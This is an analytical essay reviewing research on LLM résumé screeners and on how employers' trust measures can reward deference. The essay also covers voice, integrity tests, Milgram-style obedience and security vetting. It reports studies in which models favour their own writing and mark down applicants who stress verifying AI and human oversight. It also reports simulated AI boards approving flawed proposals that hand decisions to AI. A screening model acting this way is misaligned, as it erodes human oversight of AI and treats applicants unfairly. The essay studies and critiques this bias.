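A screener could treat every group alike and still judge qualifications poorly. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested for this with pairs of résumés that had a known right answer. They used language models to write résumés that met every stated requirement in real job advertisements, then made stronger versions by adding one to three preferred qualifications and weaker versions by removing one to three required ones. Nine models compared the résumés and could decline to choose.

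When the résumés differed by one qualification, the models picked the better one between 44% and 93% of the time, depending on the model and on which program had written the résumés. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, and GPT-5 was right 83% to 90% of the time. When the résumés differed by three qualifications, most models were right more than 95% of the time. Most mistakes were refusals to choose, which do less harm than picking the weaker candidate if a person then reads both résumés.

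When candidates were equally qualified, the correct response was to decline to choose. In software engineering, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 99% of the time and Gemma 3 12B 37%. Some models' responses described the candidates as equal but still chose one for its "better formatting", though the formatting was much the same. On real résumés from a Reddit forum, the models picked the better candidate about nine percentage points less often than on the artificial ones.

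In this test, the correct choice is the résumé that better matches the advertisement, but the applicant who submitted it wouldn't necessarily do the job better. The test is even less informative about integrity, because anyone can claim to be honest in a résumé.

Another experiment, though small, comes closer to a trust score. In *You Are Rejected!*, Fu and Shi (2025) asked nine models to act as hiring managers and assess completed personality questionnaires for software engineers. None of the models rejected anyone, and GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat each strongly recommended every candidate.

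The questionnaire itself is more relevant to deference. It comes with reference answers, which the paper treats as the company's preferences, although their origin is unclear. On a scale from 1 (disagree) to 9 (agree), the reference answer is 8 for "I am good at following procedures", 3 for "I am good at taking control" and 2 for "I really like to argue with people". A program that scored applicants by their closeness to these answers would favour compliant people. Some of the answers, such as a 9 for keeping promises, also fit trustworthiness, and someone who dislikes arguments may still refuse a bad order. But an employer could easily take a high score as a sign of reliability without noticing how much of it came from compliance.

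### A preference for machine-written applications

Applicants also use language models, and a screener may favour the way those models write. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools were common. Nine models each wrote a new career summary for every résumé, using the rest of its contents. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one, seeing only those two texts.

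The researchers measured bias as the share of pairs in which a model chose its own text minus the share in which it chose the other, and adjusted for differences in length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. GPT-4o's bias was 82%, so it would choose its own version in 91 of 100 otherwise comparable pairs. The five largest models ranged from 67% to 82%, while the smallest had no such bias. The three models checked against human raters consistently chose their own summaries even where the raters thought the human ones were better, so better writing doesn't fully explain the bias.

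Some of the bias against human writing could, however, be a general preference for machine-polished prose rather than self-preference. The results were much more mixed when models judged each other's summaries. After the same adjustments, DeepSeek-V3 still favoured its own summaries over those of GPT-4o (by 12%) and Llama 3.3 70B (by 15.5%), but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool held five people's résumés in two versions, one with the human summary and one with the model's, and the model picked four of the ten. Résumés with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. The effect would probably be smaller in a real pool, where applicants don't compete against reworded copies of their own résumés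 and differ in more than wording.

Xu and colleagues also tried two remedies. First, they instructed the models not to consider whether a person or an AI had written the text. This reduced the bias from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek-V3. Second, they took a majority vote among the large model and two very small ones, which reduced the bias to between 23% and 30% for all three large models.

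Some of the reduction in bias from voting may be noise. If coin tosses replaced the two small models, they would agree half the time and decide the vote at random. The large model would decide the other half, so the bias would halve, from 82% to 41% for GPT-4o. The real panel did better than this, at 30%, but its lower bias doesn't show that it can still recognise good candidates. Small models may be poor at this. In the test by Castleman and colleagues, the smallest model, which was larger than either of these two, found the better candidate only about two thirds of the time when the candidates differed by one qualification.

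A newer experiment suggests that such preferences shrink when a model sees the whole application. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates in each of ten jobs, and nine of the models scored them from 1 to 10. When the screeners saw the CV and the letter, the strongest self-preference was 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had essentially none. For comparison, the average gap between well-matched and moderately matched candidates, judged on CVs alone, was 2.25 points.

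In the worst combination, all 25 of the stronger candidates used one small, free model and all 25 of the weaker ones used a model that the screeners favored. About two of the stronger candidates lost their places because of the difference in writing tool. A similar number would have lost theirs anyway, because adding letters changed the ranking even when everyone used the same tool. Pagan and colleagues included no human-written letters, so their result doesn't contradict the large bias against human writing, but it shows that a preference about wording can matter much less when the screener has better evidence.

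### Applicants who trust AI and applicants who check it

Language models also tend to rate AI itself highly. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models to estimate salaries. Swapping an ordinary job title for a matched AI-related one, with all other details unchanged, raised the estimate by about 10%, although the real AI jobs paid only 2.7% more. In *BiasLab* (2026), all ten models tested leaned towards the view that AI-assisted hiring is better than human-only hiring. That view may sometimes be correct, since the AI tool studied by Avery and colleagues predicted applicants' later careers better than recruiters did.

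Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, tested whether this favour extends to applicants who express trust in AI. Their experiment is the most direct evidence on this question so far.

They started from the same public collection of résumés that Xu and colleagues used, and kept the 566 that had a self-introduction of 50 to 500 words and no mention of AI. GPT-4o then rewrote each introduction in four ways, changing as little as possible and keeping the facts:

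- The trusting version expresses confidence in AI's reliability and recommends wider automation.
- The sceptical version accepts AI as a useful tool but stresses verification and human oversight.
- The neutral version mentions practical use of AI, traceable work and routine review.
- The generalist version doesn't mention AI, and stresses communication and reliability instead.

Seven models then compared two versions of the same person's introduction and picked the stronger applicant for a named job. Each model saw every pair in both orders, so that any tendency to pick the first text would cancel out. The score is wins minus losses for the version named first, as a percentage of all pairs, so a positive score means that version won more often. Without ties, a score of 42 means it won 71% of the time, and a score of 81 means it won about 90%.

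| Model | Trusting v. sceptical | Neutral v. sceptical | Generalist v. sceptical | Trusting v. neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51 | 46 | 9 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 81 | 79 | 13 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 62 | 54 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56 | 81 | 58 | −34 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 42 | 16 | 6 | 3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 45 | 72 | 62 | −2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 53 | 72 | 21 | 16 |

The sceptical version lost every comparison, whichever model did the screening. The evidence that models favour trust in AI itself is much weaker. GPT-4o clearly preferred the trusting version to the neutral one, but Gemini 3 Flash clearly preferred the neutral one, and three other models hardly distinguished between them. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked the neutral applicant first, then the trusting one, the generalist and the sceptic. The neutral applicant also reviews work, so these two models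 weren't rewarding blind faith in AI, but they did rank the applicant who most insists on checking AI below one who never mentions it.

The sceptic's habits might be just what an employer needs in people hired to oversee AI. But Mao and colleagues report that the models often justified their choices by describing the other applicant as more "efficient" or "strategic", and treated the language of oversight as less relevant.

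### Is the penalty unfair, and how large is it?

Enthusiasm for AI may be a sign of useful skill, but that doesn't explain all the results. A marketing firm that relies on AI tools could reasonably prefer applicants keen to use them, and Mao and colleagues accept that the preference isn't wrong in every setting. But some models strongly preferred an applicant who showed no knowledge of AI to the sceptic, who did know about it. GPT-4o also favoured introductions that mentioned AI for jobs where it seems to matter little, such as chef or fitness work.

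Remarks about overseeing AI may be out of place in a chef's introduction, but that probably doesn't explain why the sceptic loses to the generalist. Praise for AI would be just as out of place, and the trusting version beat the generalist with all seven models.

The direction of the scores is more reliable than their size. The models had to choose between two texts about the same person, so almost nothing but the stance could affect the choice. Where a model reported its probability of choosing each text, Mao and colleagues counted a tie only if the two probabilities differed by less than 0.002. A split of 50.2% to 49.8% therefore counted as a full win. A score of 81 shows that GPT-4o favored the same stance in most pairs, but the preference may have been slight.

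The paper's appendix describes a more realistic test, in which two different people from the same occupation competed twice, swapping stances the second time. If the same person won both times, the result counted as a tie, because stance had not decided it. The trusting version's lead over the sceptical one dropped from 81 to 5.7 with GPT-4o and from 45 to 0.5 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Claude 3 Haiku still gave it a lead of 19. In most pairs, the differences between the two people mattered more than their stance.

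Even a small lead can matter when few applicants get through. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a sceptical introduction costs every applicant the same amount, d, measured in standard deviations. Stance then decides a pair only if the two people are less than d apart, which happens in this share of pairs:

share decided by stance = 2Φ(d/√2) − 1

Φ is the proportion of a bell curve below a given point. GPT-4o's lead of 5.7% corresponds to a penalty for sceptics of about 0.10 standard deviations. If 5% of trusting applicants reach an interview, 4.0% of equally good sceptics would. With Claude 3 Haiku, the penalty is about 0.35 standard deviations, and only 2.3% of sceptics would reach an interview. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 4.9% would. GPT-4o would only just pass the four-fifths rule, which doesn't legally apply to opinions about AI, and Claude 3 Haiku would fail it badly.

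These figures are rough, and they come from screeners that read only self-introductions. With full résumés, the penalty might shrink further, as the preference for certain writing tools did in the cover-letter experiment. It might also grow if an applicant's doubts about AI came up again in an interview or a questionnaire.

Mao and colleagues ran their models with reasoning switched off, and the newest date from late 2025. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer models. Racial bias changed direction between model generations, so the penalty for scepticism could have changed too.

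### Simulated boards

Mao and colleagues also simulated what might happen if the applicants whom the screeners favoured came to run an organisation. GPT-4o played every member of a series of five-person company boards, which decided by majority vote. All the members of a given board received the same description of a trusting, sceptical, neutral or generalist professional.

The boards voted on proposals of two or three sentences. About half the proposals were sound, and the rest had a fatal flaw, such as projected savings larger than the department's budget or an AI agent with no spending limit. Some would hand executive decisions to AI, while others concerned ordinary business. Each proposal appeared twice, once labeled as written by a human and once as written by an AI. All boards received the same analysis from an "AI Strategic Advisor".

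The table shows the percentage of proposals that each board approved, combining the votes under both labels.

| Board | Sound proposals | All flawed proposals | Flawed, handing decisions to AI | Flawed, ordinary business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 97.5 | 86.5 | 100 | 72 |
| Neutral | 100 | 77.0 | 95 | 58 |
| Generalist | 97.5 | 51.4 | 55 | 47 |
| Sceptical | 97.5 | 14.9 | 13 | 17 |

The sceptical board approved as many sound proposals as the trusting board, but far fewer flawed ones. It also did better on flawed proposals unrelated to AI. The neutral board, made up of the kind of applicant that Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet favoured most, approved more than three quarters of the flawed proposals.

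However, the descriptions given to the board members make these results much less surprising. Those for trusting members stated that human judgement is often slow or biased while AI is objective, and those for sceptical members stated that AI often makes things up without strict oversight. Every member then read an analysis labelled as the work of an AI. The difference between the boards may therefore largely reflect GPT-4o following its instructions. A real manager who writes enthusiastically about AI in a résumé may still notice savings that exceed the budget.

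Even the generalist board, whose members were described as unfamiliar with AI, approved half the flawed proposals. GPT-4o was apparently not very good at finding the flaws unless it was encouraged to be suspicious. Repeating the experiment with other models or with human board members would show how much of the gap comes from that weakness. Mao and colleagues warn against treating the simulation as direct evidence about real organisations.

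The link between hiring and the boards is also an assumption. A screener with a slight preference would not fill all five seats with trusting people, and the experiment included no mixed boards, where one sceptic might have persuaded the others. The full loop, in which the people selected then choose and rate their successors, remains untested.

### Trying to remove the penalty

The simplest remedy would be to tell the screener to disregard what applicants think of AI. Mao and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, and the trusting version's lead over the generalist fell from 81 to 4. But the sceptic fell further behind both the generalist, whose lead over it rose from 13 to 82, and the neutral version, whose lead rose from 79 to 92. Telling the model to act as a human recruiter changed little.

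Under the proposed remedy, Merit-Attitude Factorization, the model gives each applicant separate marks for skills, impact, professionalism and attitude to AI. The total is the average of the first three marks, so attitude should no longer affect it. The table compares scores under the original instructions with scores under this method.

| Comparison | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | Gemini 3 Flash before | Gemini 3 Flash after |
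|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting v. generalist | 81 | 14 | 51 | 16 |
| Trusting v. neutral | 37 | −11 | −34 | −51 |
| Trusting v. sceptical | 81 | 54 | 56 | 44 |
| Neutral v. sceptical | 79 | 78 | 81 | 69 |
| Generalist v. sceptical | 13 | 63 | 58 | 80 |

The method removed most of the advantage that trusting applicants had over people who didn't mention AI. It did much less for sceptics, who still lost every comparison and did considerably worse against generalists. An employer who looked only at the top row would think the method had worked.

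Mao and colleagues suggest that a sentence about human oversight expresses an attitude but can also be evidence of a useful skill. If the model counts the whole sentence only as attitude, the sceptic loses credit for the skill. Separate marks may also fail to isolate attitude, because a model biased against an introduction can lower its marks for impact or professionalism instead. Human raters do something similar when one impression of a person affects all their other judgements.

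The test of the remedy has the same measurement problem as the original test, because the models still had to name a winner. Some of the remaining scores could therefore reflect very small differences in marks. Publishing the marks and allowing ties would show whether the sceptic loses by a tenth of a point or by two points.

### Would a human reviewer correct the screener?

Many employers rely on a person to check the model's recommendations. Wilson and colleagues ran an experiment with simulated AI recommendations for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each scenario, people had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. The researchers varied whether the AI made recommendations and how strongly these favoured White or non-White candidates.

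Without AI recommendations, or with balanced ones, people chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. When the AI favoured one group, people did too, choosing its preferred candidates up to 90% of the time. They followed it whether its preferences matched or contradicted common racial stereotypes, so their own prejudices can't fully explain this. Under some conditions, the recommendations influenced even people who thought they were poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made people up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job.

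The researchers made the competing candidates about equally qualified, so reviewers could follow the AI without choosing a weaker candidate. Each reviewer also saw only four scenarios, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would follow an AI's recommendation to choose someone clearly worse. But a screener's slight preference has the most influence when applicants are similarly qualified.

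A bias against AI sceptics would probably be harder to notice than one against a racial group. The reviewers could see signs of race in names and club memberships, and most people know that racial discrimination is wrong. A recruiter who reads that one applicant seems more "strategic" than another has no similar reason to suspect bias. A reviewer who sees only the shortlist would also not see the sceptics the model left out.

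## What studies of people at work show about trust and deference

The invented example with two traits left open whether real supervisors give deferential people better ratings and whether deferential people tend to have more integrity. Management researchers have studied the first question by looking at the ratings of employees who speak up. Psychologists have studied the second less directly, by looking at how personality relates to obedience and to readiness to report wrongdoing.

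### How supervisors rate people who speak up

Researchers use the term "voice" for speaking up to improve something at work. In *The risks and rewards of speaking up* (2012), Burris distinguished challenging voice, which aims to change an accepted policy or practice, from supportive voice, which defends one. The Institute for Public Relations summarises the paper's three studies, the first of which covered 281 store managers and their supervisors in 281 restaurants. People who challenged more tended to get worse performance ratings, while those who voiced support got better ones. *Expanding our Understanding of Constructive Voice* (Newton, 2018) quotes one statement used to measure challenge: "I challenge my District Manager to deal with problems around here".

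Those ratings could have been fair, since a manager whose restaurant is struggling has more problems to raise and may also be doing a worse job. Burris therefore ran two experiments. In the first, 45 business students and working professionals played the manager and read either challenging or supportive comments from an employee. They rated the challenging employee as less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer, and were less likely to accept that employee's ideas. In the second, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned the supplies for a new music department in a small chain of bookshops. Team leaders again gave lower performance ratings to members who challenged more.

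Burris thinks managers give challengers lower performance ratings because they feel threatened and then question the employee's loyalty. If that is right, ratings of trustworthiness may fall even more than ratings of performance, because many people consider loyalty part of being trustworthy. But the experiment with written comments compared challengers only with people who defended existing policy, not with people who kept quiet, so the managers may have been rewarding support as much as punishing challenge.

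A challenge can also be either a new idea or a complaint. Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms*, pooled the results of earlier studies and examined the two separately. Promotive voice, which suggests improvements, was associated with better job performance, while prohibitive voice, which warns about problems, risks or wrongdoing, was associated with worse performance. The cook who refused to serve spoiled chicken was using prohibitive voice, as is anyone who reports a safety fault or a false invoice.

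This is a correlation, and some people who complain a lot may really be worse at their jobs. A model fitted to the ratings would learn the same preference either way.

### Why general measures of voice can mislead

Studies that don't separate suggestions from warnings usually find that speaking up benefits employees. *Employee proactivity in organizations* (Thomas, Whitman and Viswesvaran, 2010) pooled 103 samples on speaking up and other kinds of initiative at work. *The Agency to Implement Voice* (Burris, McClean and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in this analysis, speaking up had a corrected correlation of 0.59 with subjective measures of performance, such as supervisors' ratings. The correlation with objective measures, such as sales, was only 0.09 and not statistically significant, although very few studies had such measures.

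People who speak up get much better ratings without clearly producing more. Supervisors may value ideas that help the whole team but don't show up in one person's sales. The same supervisor also often rates both how much employees speak up and how well they perform, and may remember the employees they like as having made more suggestions. Chamberlin and colleagues found that the link between speaking up in general and job performance was no longer significant once they controlled for how well people did their tasks and how much they helped beyond their formal duties. This suggests that speaking up in itself adds little to a rating.

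An average of this kind can also hide a penalty for warnings. In an invented example, a supervisor rates staff from 1 to 5. People who neither suggest nor warn get 3.0 on average, making suggestions adds 0.4, and giving warnings subtracts 0.3. Suggesting and warning tend to go together (the types of voice that Newton measured correlated at 0.46 to 0.60), so most people in the example do both or neither, which gives a correlation of 0.60 between the two.

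| Staff | Share of staff | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest but never warn | 10% | 3.4 |
| Suggest and warn | 40% | 3.1 |
| Neither | 40% | 3.0 |
| Warn but never suggest | 10% | 2.7 |

People who speak up in any way average 3.08, so the supervisor seems to welcome voice slightly. Even a direct comparison shows only a small difference, with people who warn averaging 3.02 and people who don't averaging 3.08, because most of those who warn also make suggestions. But a model whose features distinguish warnings from suggestions would learn the full 0.3 penalty for warning. It would give its highest scores to people who have plenty of ideas and never mention a problem. An employer that hired them could easily believe its workforce was outspoken.

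### When objecting costs less

Nieberle and Fladerer (2025), in *Voice Echoes*, reviewed 163 articles on what happens after employees speak up. Most of the research on performance ratings found that employees who spoke up got better ones. Managers and colleagues had more mixed reactions to warnings, which Nieberle and Fladerer think is partly because warnings are harder to recognise as well meant. There was also less research on warnings, because the most common questionnaires mainly measure suggestions.

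How an employee objects also affects the manager's response. Managers are more likely to feel threatened if the employee objects in public, goes over their head or criticises their proposal instead of discussing the task. They are more receptive when the employee phrases the objection as a question. Ratings may therefore reward tact more than silence, and an employer can reasonably want tactful staff. But some situations leave little room for tact, and a gentle question might not have stopped the spoiled chicken from being served.

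Newton also describes a 2014 study by Huang and colleagues in which warnings could raise an employee's ratings for performance and promotability when the employee and supervisor were on good terms. Supervisors still reacted worse to frequent warnings than to frequent suggestions. Newton suggests that supervisors probably dislike warnings because solving the problem takes up their time and because the problem may reflect badly on their management. The penalty for giving warnings could therefore be absent at one firm and severe at another, and a developer who receives only the ratings could not tell the two firms apart.

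Interviewers may react differently from supervisors. According to Nieberle and Fladerer, a 2011 study by Podsakoff and colleagues found that job applicants who said they had spoken up in the past got better evaluations and higher salary recommendations. An interviewer has little to fear from hearing about a bad policy at another employer. A model trained on the label "hired" could therefore raise outspoken applicants' scores, while a model trained on supervisors' ratings at the same firm lowered them.

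Burris and colleagues describe earlier research by Detert and colleagues (2013) in which business units did better when employees took their ideas and concerns to leaders, and worse when they took them to co-workers, who had less power to act. In their own data on sales staff at a US insurance company, Burris and colleagues found that the effect of speaking up on an employee's own performance depended on whether the listener was a boss or a colleague, and on how competent the listener was. Gains with some listeners and losses with others may partly explain why Thomas and colleagues found almost no average link between speaking up and objective performance.

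### What integrity tests ask and predict

Employers have long tried to measure trustworthiness with questionnaires called integrity tests. Overt tests include direct questions about dishonesty, such as whether the applicant has ever stolen at work, how common they think theft is, and how severely employers should punish it. Personality-based tests, whose purpose is less obvious, cover things like self-control, risk-taking and attitudes to rules.

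Two large reviews produced very different estimates of how well integrity tests predict job performance. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1993) combined 665 results and estimated a correlation of 0.41 between test scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) included only studies that met stricter standards and estimated a correlation of 0.15. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.41 means that about 63% of people in the top half on the test are also in the top half on performance. A correlation of 0.15 lowers that to about 55%, and a test unrelated to performance would give 50%.

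Differences in how the two reviews corrected their figures explain only a small part of the gap. When Van Iddekinge and colleagues also adjusted for employers having already rejected some low scorers, their estimate rose only from 0.15 to 0.18. The estimates differed more by who did the research, with 0.27 for studies by the tests' publishers and 0.12 for studies by others. Ones and colleagues replied that the newer review had left out too much of the evidence.

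Integrity tests are meant to predict misconduct more than performance, and Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a higher correlation with misconduct, 0.32. It was 0.42 when people reported their own misconduct but only 0.15 when the evidence came from employers' records. The 0.15 may understate how well the tests work, because employers never find out about most petty theft. But people who readily admit to faults will do so both on the test and in a survey about misconduct, which alone would produce a correlation.

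Definitions of misconduct can also include a failure to defer. Ones and colleagues counted disciplinary problems alongside theft and absence. Hogan and Hogan, who developed a personality-based test in the 1980s, listed insubordination with theft and lying among the unreliable behaviours the test should predict. If the head cook reports the refusal to serve the chicken as insubordination, the honest cook has a disciplinary record and the cook who served it does not, so a test that favours the second cook would appear to work.

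### Traits that integrity and obedience may share

People who score higher on integrity tests also tend to score higher on conscientiousness and agreeableness, two of the traits in the Big Five, the most common model of personality. Conscientiousness covers self-discipline, organisation and a sense of duty. Agreeableness covers warmth and cooperation, and in one standard version of the model it also includes compliance. A trust score that rewards agreeableness may therefore reward some compliance by definition.

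There is also evidence that extreme deference to authority is a warning sign of misconduct. *Compatibility Assessment and Prediction of Misconduct* (Schneider, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) reviewed research on predicting misconduct for the US Department of Defense, which wanted better ways to select military recruits. The review identified 17 predictors, including dishonesty, impulsivity, heavy drinking and authoritarianism. Schneider and colleagues define authoritarianism as a combination of intolerance of opposing views, rigid attachment to traditional values, antidemocratic attitudes and uncritical acceptance of authority. People who score high on it are more likely to condone violent and unjust behaviour and to commit sexual harassment.

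On this evidence, recruiters shouldn't take uncritical obedience as a sign of good character. But authoritarianism combines several traits, and the harassment may have more to do with intolerance than with obedience. Someone who defers to a manager out of politeness or fear of losing the job isn't necessarily authoritarian.

### A game show with electric shocks

*Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm* (Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues, 2015) compared people's personalities with their obedience to a harmful order. The study used a version of psychologist Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiment, in which many ordinary people gave a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because a researcher told them to.

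The new version took place in a French television studio. Adults from the Paris area believed they were helping to test a game show pilot. A rigged draw made each of them the questioner and an actor the contestant, who had to memorise 27 word pairs. After each wrong answer, the questioner had to give a stronger shock, in steps of 20 volts up to 460. The shocks were fake, but the questioner heard recorded grunts, then screams and pleas to stop, then silence after 420 volts. If questioners hesitated, the host urged them on up to five times, with lines such as "the rules say you must go on".

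In the standard version, 81% of questioners continued to the end. When a production assistant ran on stage and called the game immoral, 74% still did. When the host left early on and the questioners had to carry on alone, 28% went to the end, although just seven people took part in that version.

About eight months later, the researchers phoned people from the three versions in which the host had stayed, for what they said was an opinion poll unrelated to the show. The 66 people who took part rated how well 40 adjectives described them, which gave a score for each of the Big Five traits. The highest shock people had given correlated at 0.26 with agreeableness and 0.34 with conscientiousness, and hardly at all with the other three traits.

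As a rough illustration, suppose an employer had added these people's scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness and called the total "reliability". Given the correlation between the two traits in the sample, the total would have correlated with the shock level at about 0.37. Choosing people with high totals would have favored those somewhat more likely to keep pressing the handles.

The evidence for this is thin, however. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.03 to 0.47 for agreeableness and from 0.11 to 0.54 for conscientiousness, so either relationship could be weak or fairly strong. The researchers had predicted both results, but only conscientiousness passes a common correction for testing two predictions, which halves the usual 5% threshold to 2.5%. The correlations also depend heavily on the few people who stopped before the maximum shock, only about 16 of the 69 eligible for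 the survey, judging by the percentages for each version.

The delay is also a problem because the experience may have changed how people described themselves. Someone who had obeyed to the end might prefer to think of this as cooperation. Bègue and colleagues think a large effect of this kind is unlikely, since personality is fairly stable and the survey came months later.

Other experiments have given inconsistent results. Elms and Milgram (1966) found that fully obedient participants in the original research scored higher on measures of authoritarianism and social responsibility, but many later studies found no link between personality and obedience. One of these, by Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012), tested a choice closer to one an employee might face. A researcher asked students to write a statement encouraging others to join an unethical experiment, and they could comply, refuse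 or report the researcher to an ethics committee. None of the standard personality measures distinguished those who obeyed from those who didn't. This doesn't refute the game-show result, because the task didn't involve giving shocks, but an employer shouldn't assume that agreeable people will obey every kind of bad order.

The game-show result, even if right, also doesn't show that integrity tests select obedient people. Suppose an integrity test correlates at 0.4 with conscientiousness, and conscientiousness correlates at 0.34 with obedience. If the test and obedience have nothing else in common, they will correlate at 0.4 × 0.34, or about 0.14. But these two figures allow any correlation from −0.73 to almost 1, because the test also measures things other than conscientiousness, which may make people more or less likely to obey. To find out, researchers would have to give the same people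 both an integrity test and an order they ought to refuse.

### Who says they would report wrongdoing

If honest people are the ones who object, objectors should score well on a good measure of honesty. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 studies of what makes people more or less willing to report illegal or immoral conduct in their organisation, known as whistleblowing. More honest people had stronger intentions to report it, while those who scored high on Machiavellianism, a tendency to deceive and manipulate others for one's own benefit, had weaker intentions.

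Only two of the 217 studies support the result for honesty, and the evidence for the Machiavellianism result is also limited. A related finding has more support. In 18 of 19 studies, people who felt personally responsible for dealing with the wrongdoing were more willing to report it, and the remaining study found this only when they could report anonymously.

In ten of the studies that Nicholls and colleagues reviewed, people who were more committed to their organisation were more willing to report wrongdoing, and in 16 studies, so were people who trusted their organisation and its management. The managers in Burris's experiments, by contrast, regarded people who challenged policies as less loyal. Reporting wrongdoing is different from questioning a policy, but a manager who assumes that critics don't care about the firm could easily be wrong.

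People may not act on these intentions, though. More than half of the 217 studies asked what people would do in a hypothetical situation, and only 30 dealt with past events. In the experiment by Bocchiaro and colleagues, nearly two thirds of a separate group of students, who were only told about the situation, predicted that they would report the unethical request. Of the students who actually received the request, fewer than one in ten reported it, and about three quarters complied.

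Questionnaires may also exaggerate the link between honesty and reporting. Someone who wants to make a good impression will claim to be both honest and brave enough to report a crime. A job applicant has even more reason to do this than a study volunteer.

Personality only partly explains people's willingness to report wrongdoing. Fifteen studies found that people were less willing to report it if they might lose money or their job, and all 14 studies that looked at the seriousness of the offence found that people were more willing to report worse ones. An employer can therefore encourage people to report problems by protecting those who do, whoever it hires.

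Bad ratings may discourage reporting too. One study in the review found that employees with a negative performance evaluation were less inclined to blow the whistle. If supervisors mark people down for giving warnings, some may stop giving them. The next records would then contain fewer objectors, even if everyone kept their job. A single study isn't much evidence for such a loop, and employees with poor ratings may keep quiet because they expect nobody to believe them.

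If honest people are more likely to object, that would help an employer that measures honesty well. As in the two-trait example, it would make things worse for an employer whose model learns from supervisors who like agreement, because those supervisors would give lower ratings to some of the people the employer wants.

### Personality tests as a way to keep out unions

A preference for deference would be accidental in the cases so far, but some American employers in the first half of the twentieth century deliberately selected for it, under the name of "adjustment".

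The first formal personality questionnaire dates from 1917, when the US Army wanted to identify soldiers who might break down under bombardment. Businesses soon had their own versions, such as the Bernreuter Personality Inventory and the Humm-Wadsworth Temperament Scale. Many of these tests were designed to detect "maladjusted" people, whom employers expected to cause trouble at work.

Mongin, who has studied how factories used such tests between 1924 and 1955, describes "maladjustment" as a deliberately vague term. One researcher in 1947 defined it partly as deviation "from the accepted norms of the group to which the individual belongs". By that definition, a worker who wanted a union in a factory that had never had one could count as maladjusted, as could the only honest clerk in a corrupt office.

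In the 1930s, the New Deal gave American workers new legal protection, and more of them began to sympathise with unions. According to Mongin, this alarmed factory managers, who turned to personality tests to find the "best workers", meaning the least politically active. The American Prospect connects the tests to a federal ban on blacklisting union supporters. Under the ban, employers could still reject applicants over their answers to a questionnaire.

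The magazine overstates the case when it calls this the original purpose of testing people before hiring them. The army's questionnaire came first, and Mongin's history begins in 1924, before the New Deal. Employers also had ordinary reasons to want calm, cooperative staff.

Neither account shows how well the tests identified union supporters. Union support is also an imperfect sign of independence, because some people join a union to go along with their colleagues. The best modern evidence on whether activists are less obedient is also weak. Bègue and colleagues report that women who were willing to strike or occupy a factory gave weaker shocks, but the sample included only 31 women, and there was no such relationship among the men. The paper's description of its scale would reverse the result for women, so the description is probably wrong.

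Some of the same preferences appear in newer tests. The American Prospect describes hiring tests that count a "focus on pay, benefits, and status" against applicants and a "focus on enjoyment of the job" in their favour. Even an employer who used such questions to find motivated people, without thinking about unions, would mark down many of the applicants most likely to ask for a raise or organise their colleagues.

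## Vetting people for positions of trust

Unlike the factory managers who used personality tests against unions and kept their criteria vague, the US government publishes the criteria it uses to decide whom to trust, so outsiders can at least see what a model might learn from its decisions. The government page *Trusted Workforce 2.0* defines personnel vetting as the process the government uses to evaluate "the trustworthiness of its workforce". All federal employees, contractors and members of the armed forces go through it, according to *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), a guide for applicants published by the research organisation RAND. People whose jobs require classified information also need a security clearance.

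### From questionnaire to clearance

To fill a job that requires a security clearance, an agency makes a conditional offer and sponsors the applicant for the clearance. The applicant fills in a questionnaire, and investigators then check records and conduct interviews. The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does about 95% of the government's background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO. Investigators only collect information, and an adjudicator then reads the file and decides whether the applicant is eligible. People who receive a clearance undergo continuous vetting, in which computer systems check for new problems for as long as they hold it.

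Adjudicators must follow the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), issued by the Director of National Intelligence as Security Executive Agent. The 13 guidelines cover matters such as foreign contacts, debts, drugs, crime and the handling of protected information, and each lists circumstances that can excuse a problem. For example, debts count for less if someone lost a job and then acted responsibly. Adjudicators weigh favourable and unfavourable information about the whole person, but they resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

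According to the guideline on allegiance, "there is no positive test for allegiance", only negative indicators. Much the same is true of trustworthiness in general. An investigator can find an unpaid debt or a hidden foreign passport, but can't observe whether someone would refuse a bribe. The files of trusted staff are therefore mostly ones in which nobody found anything seriously wrong.

### Where software makes decisions

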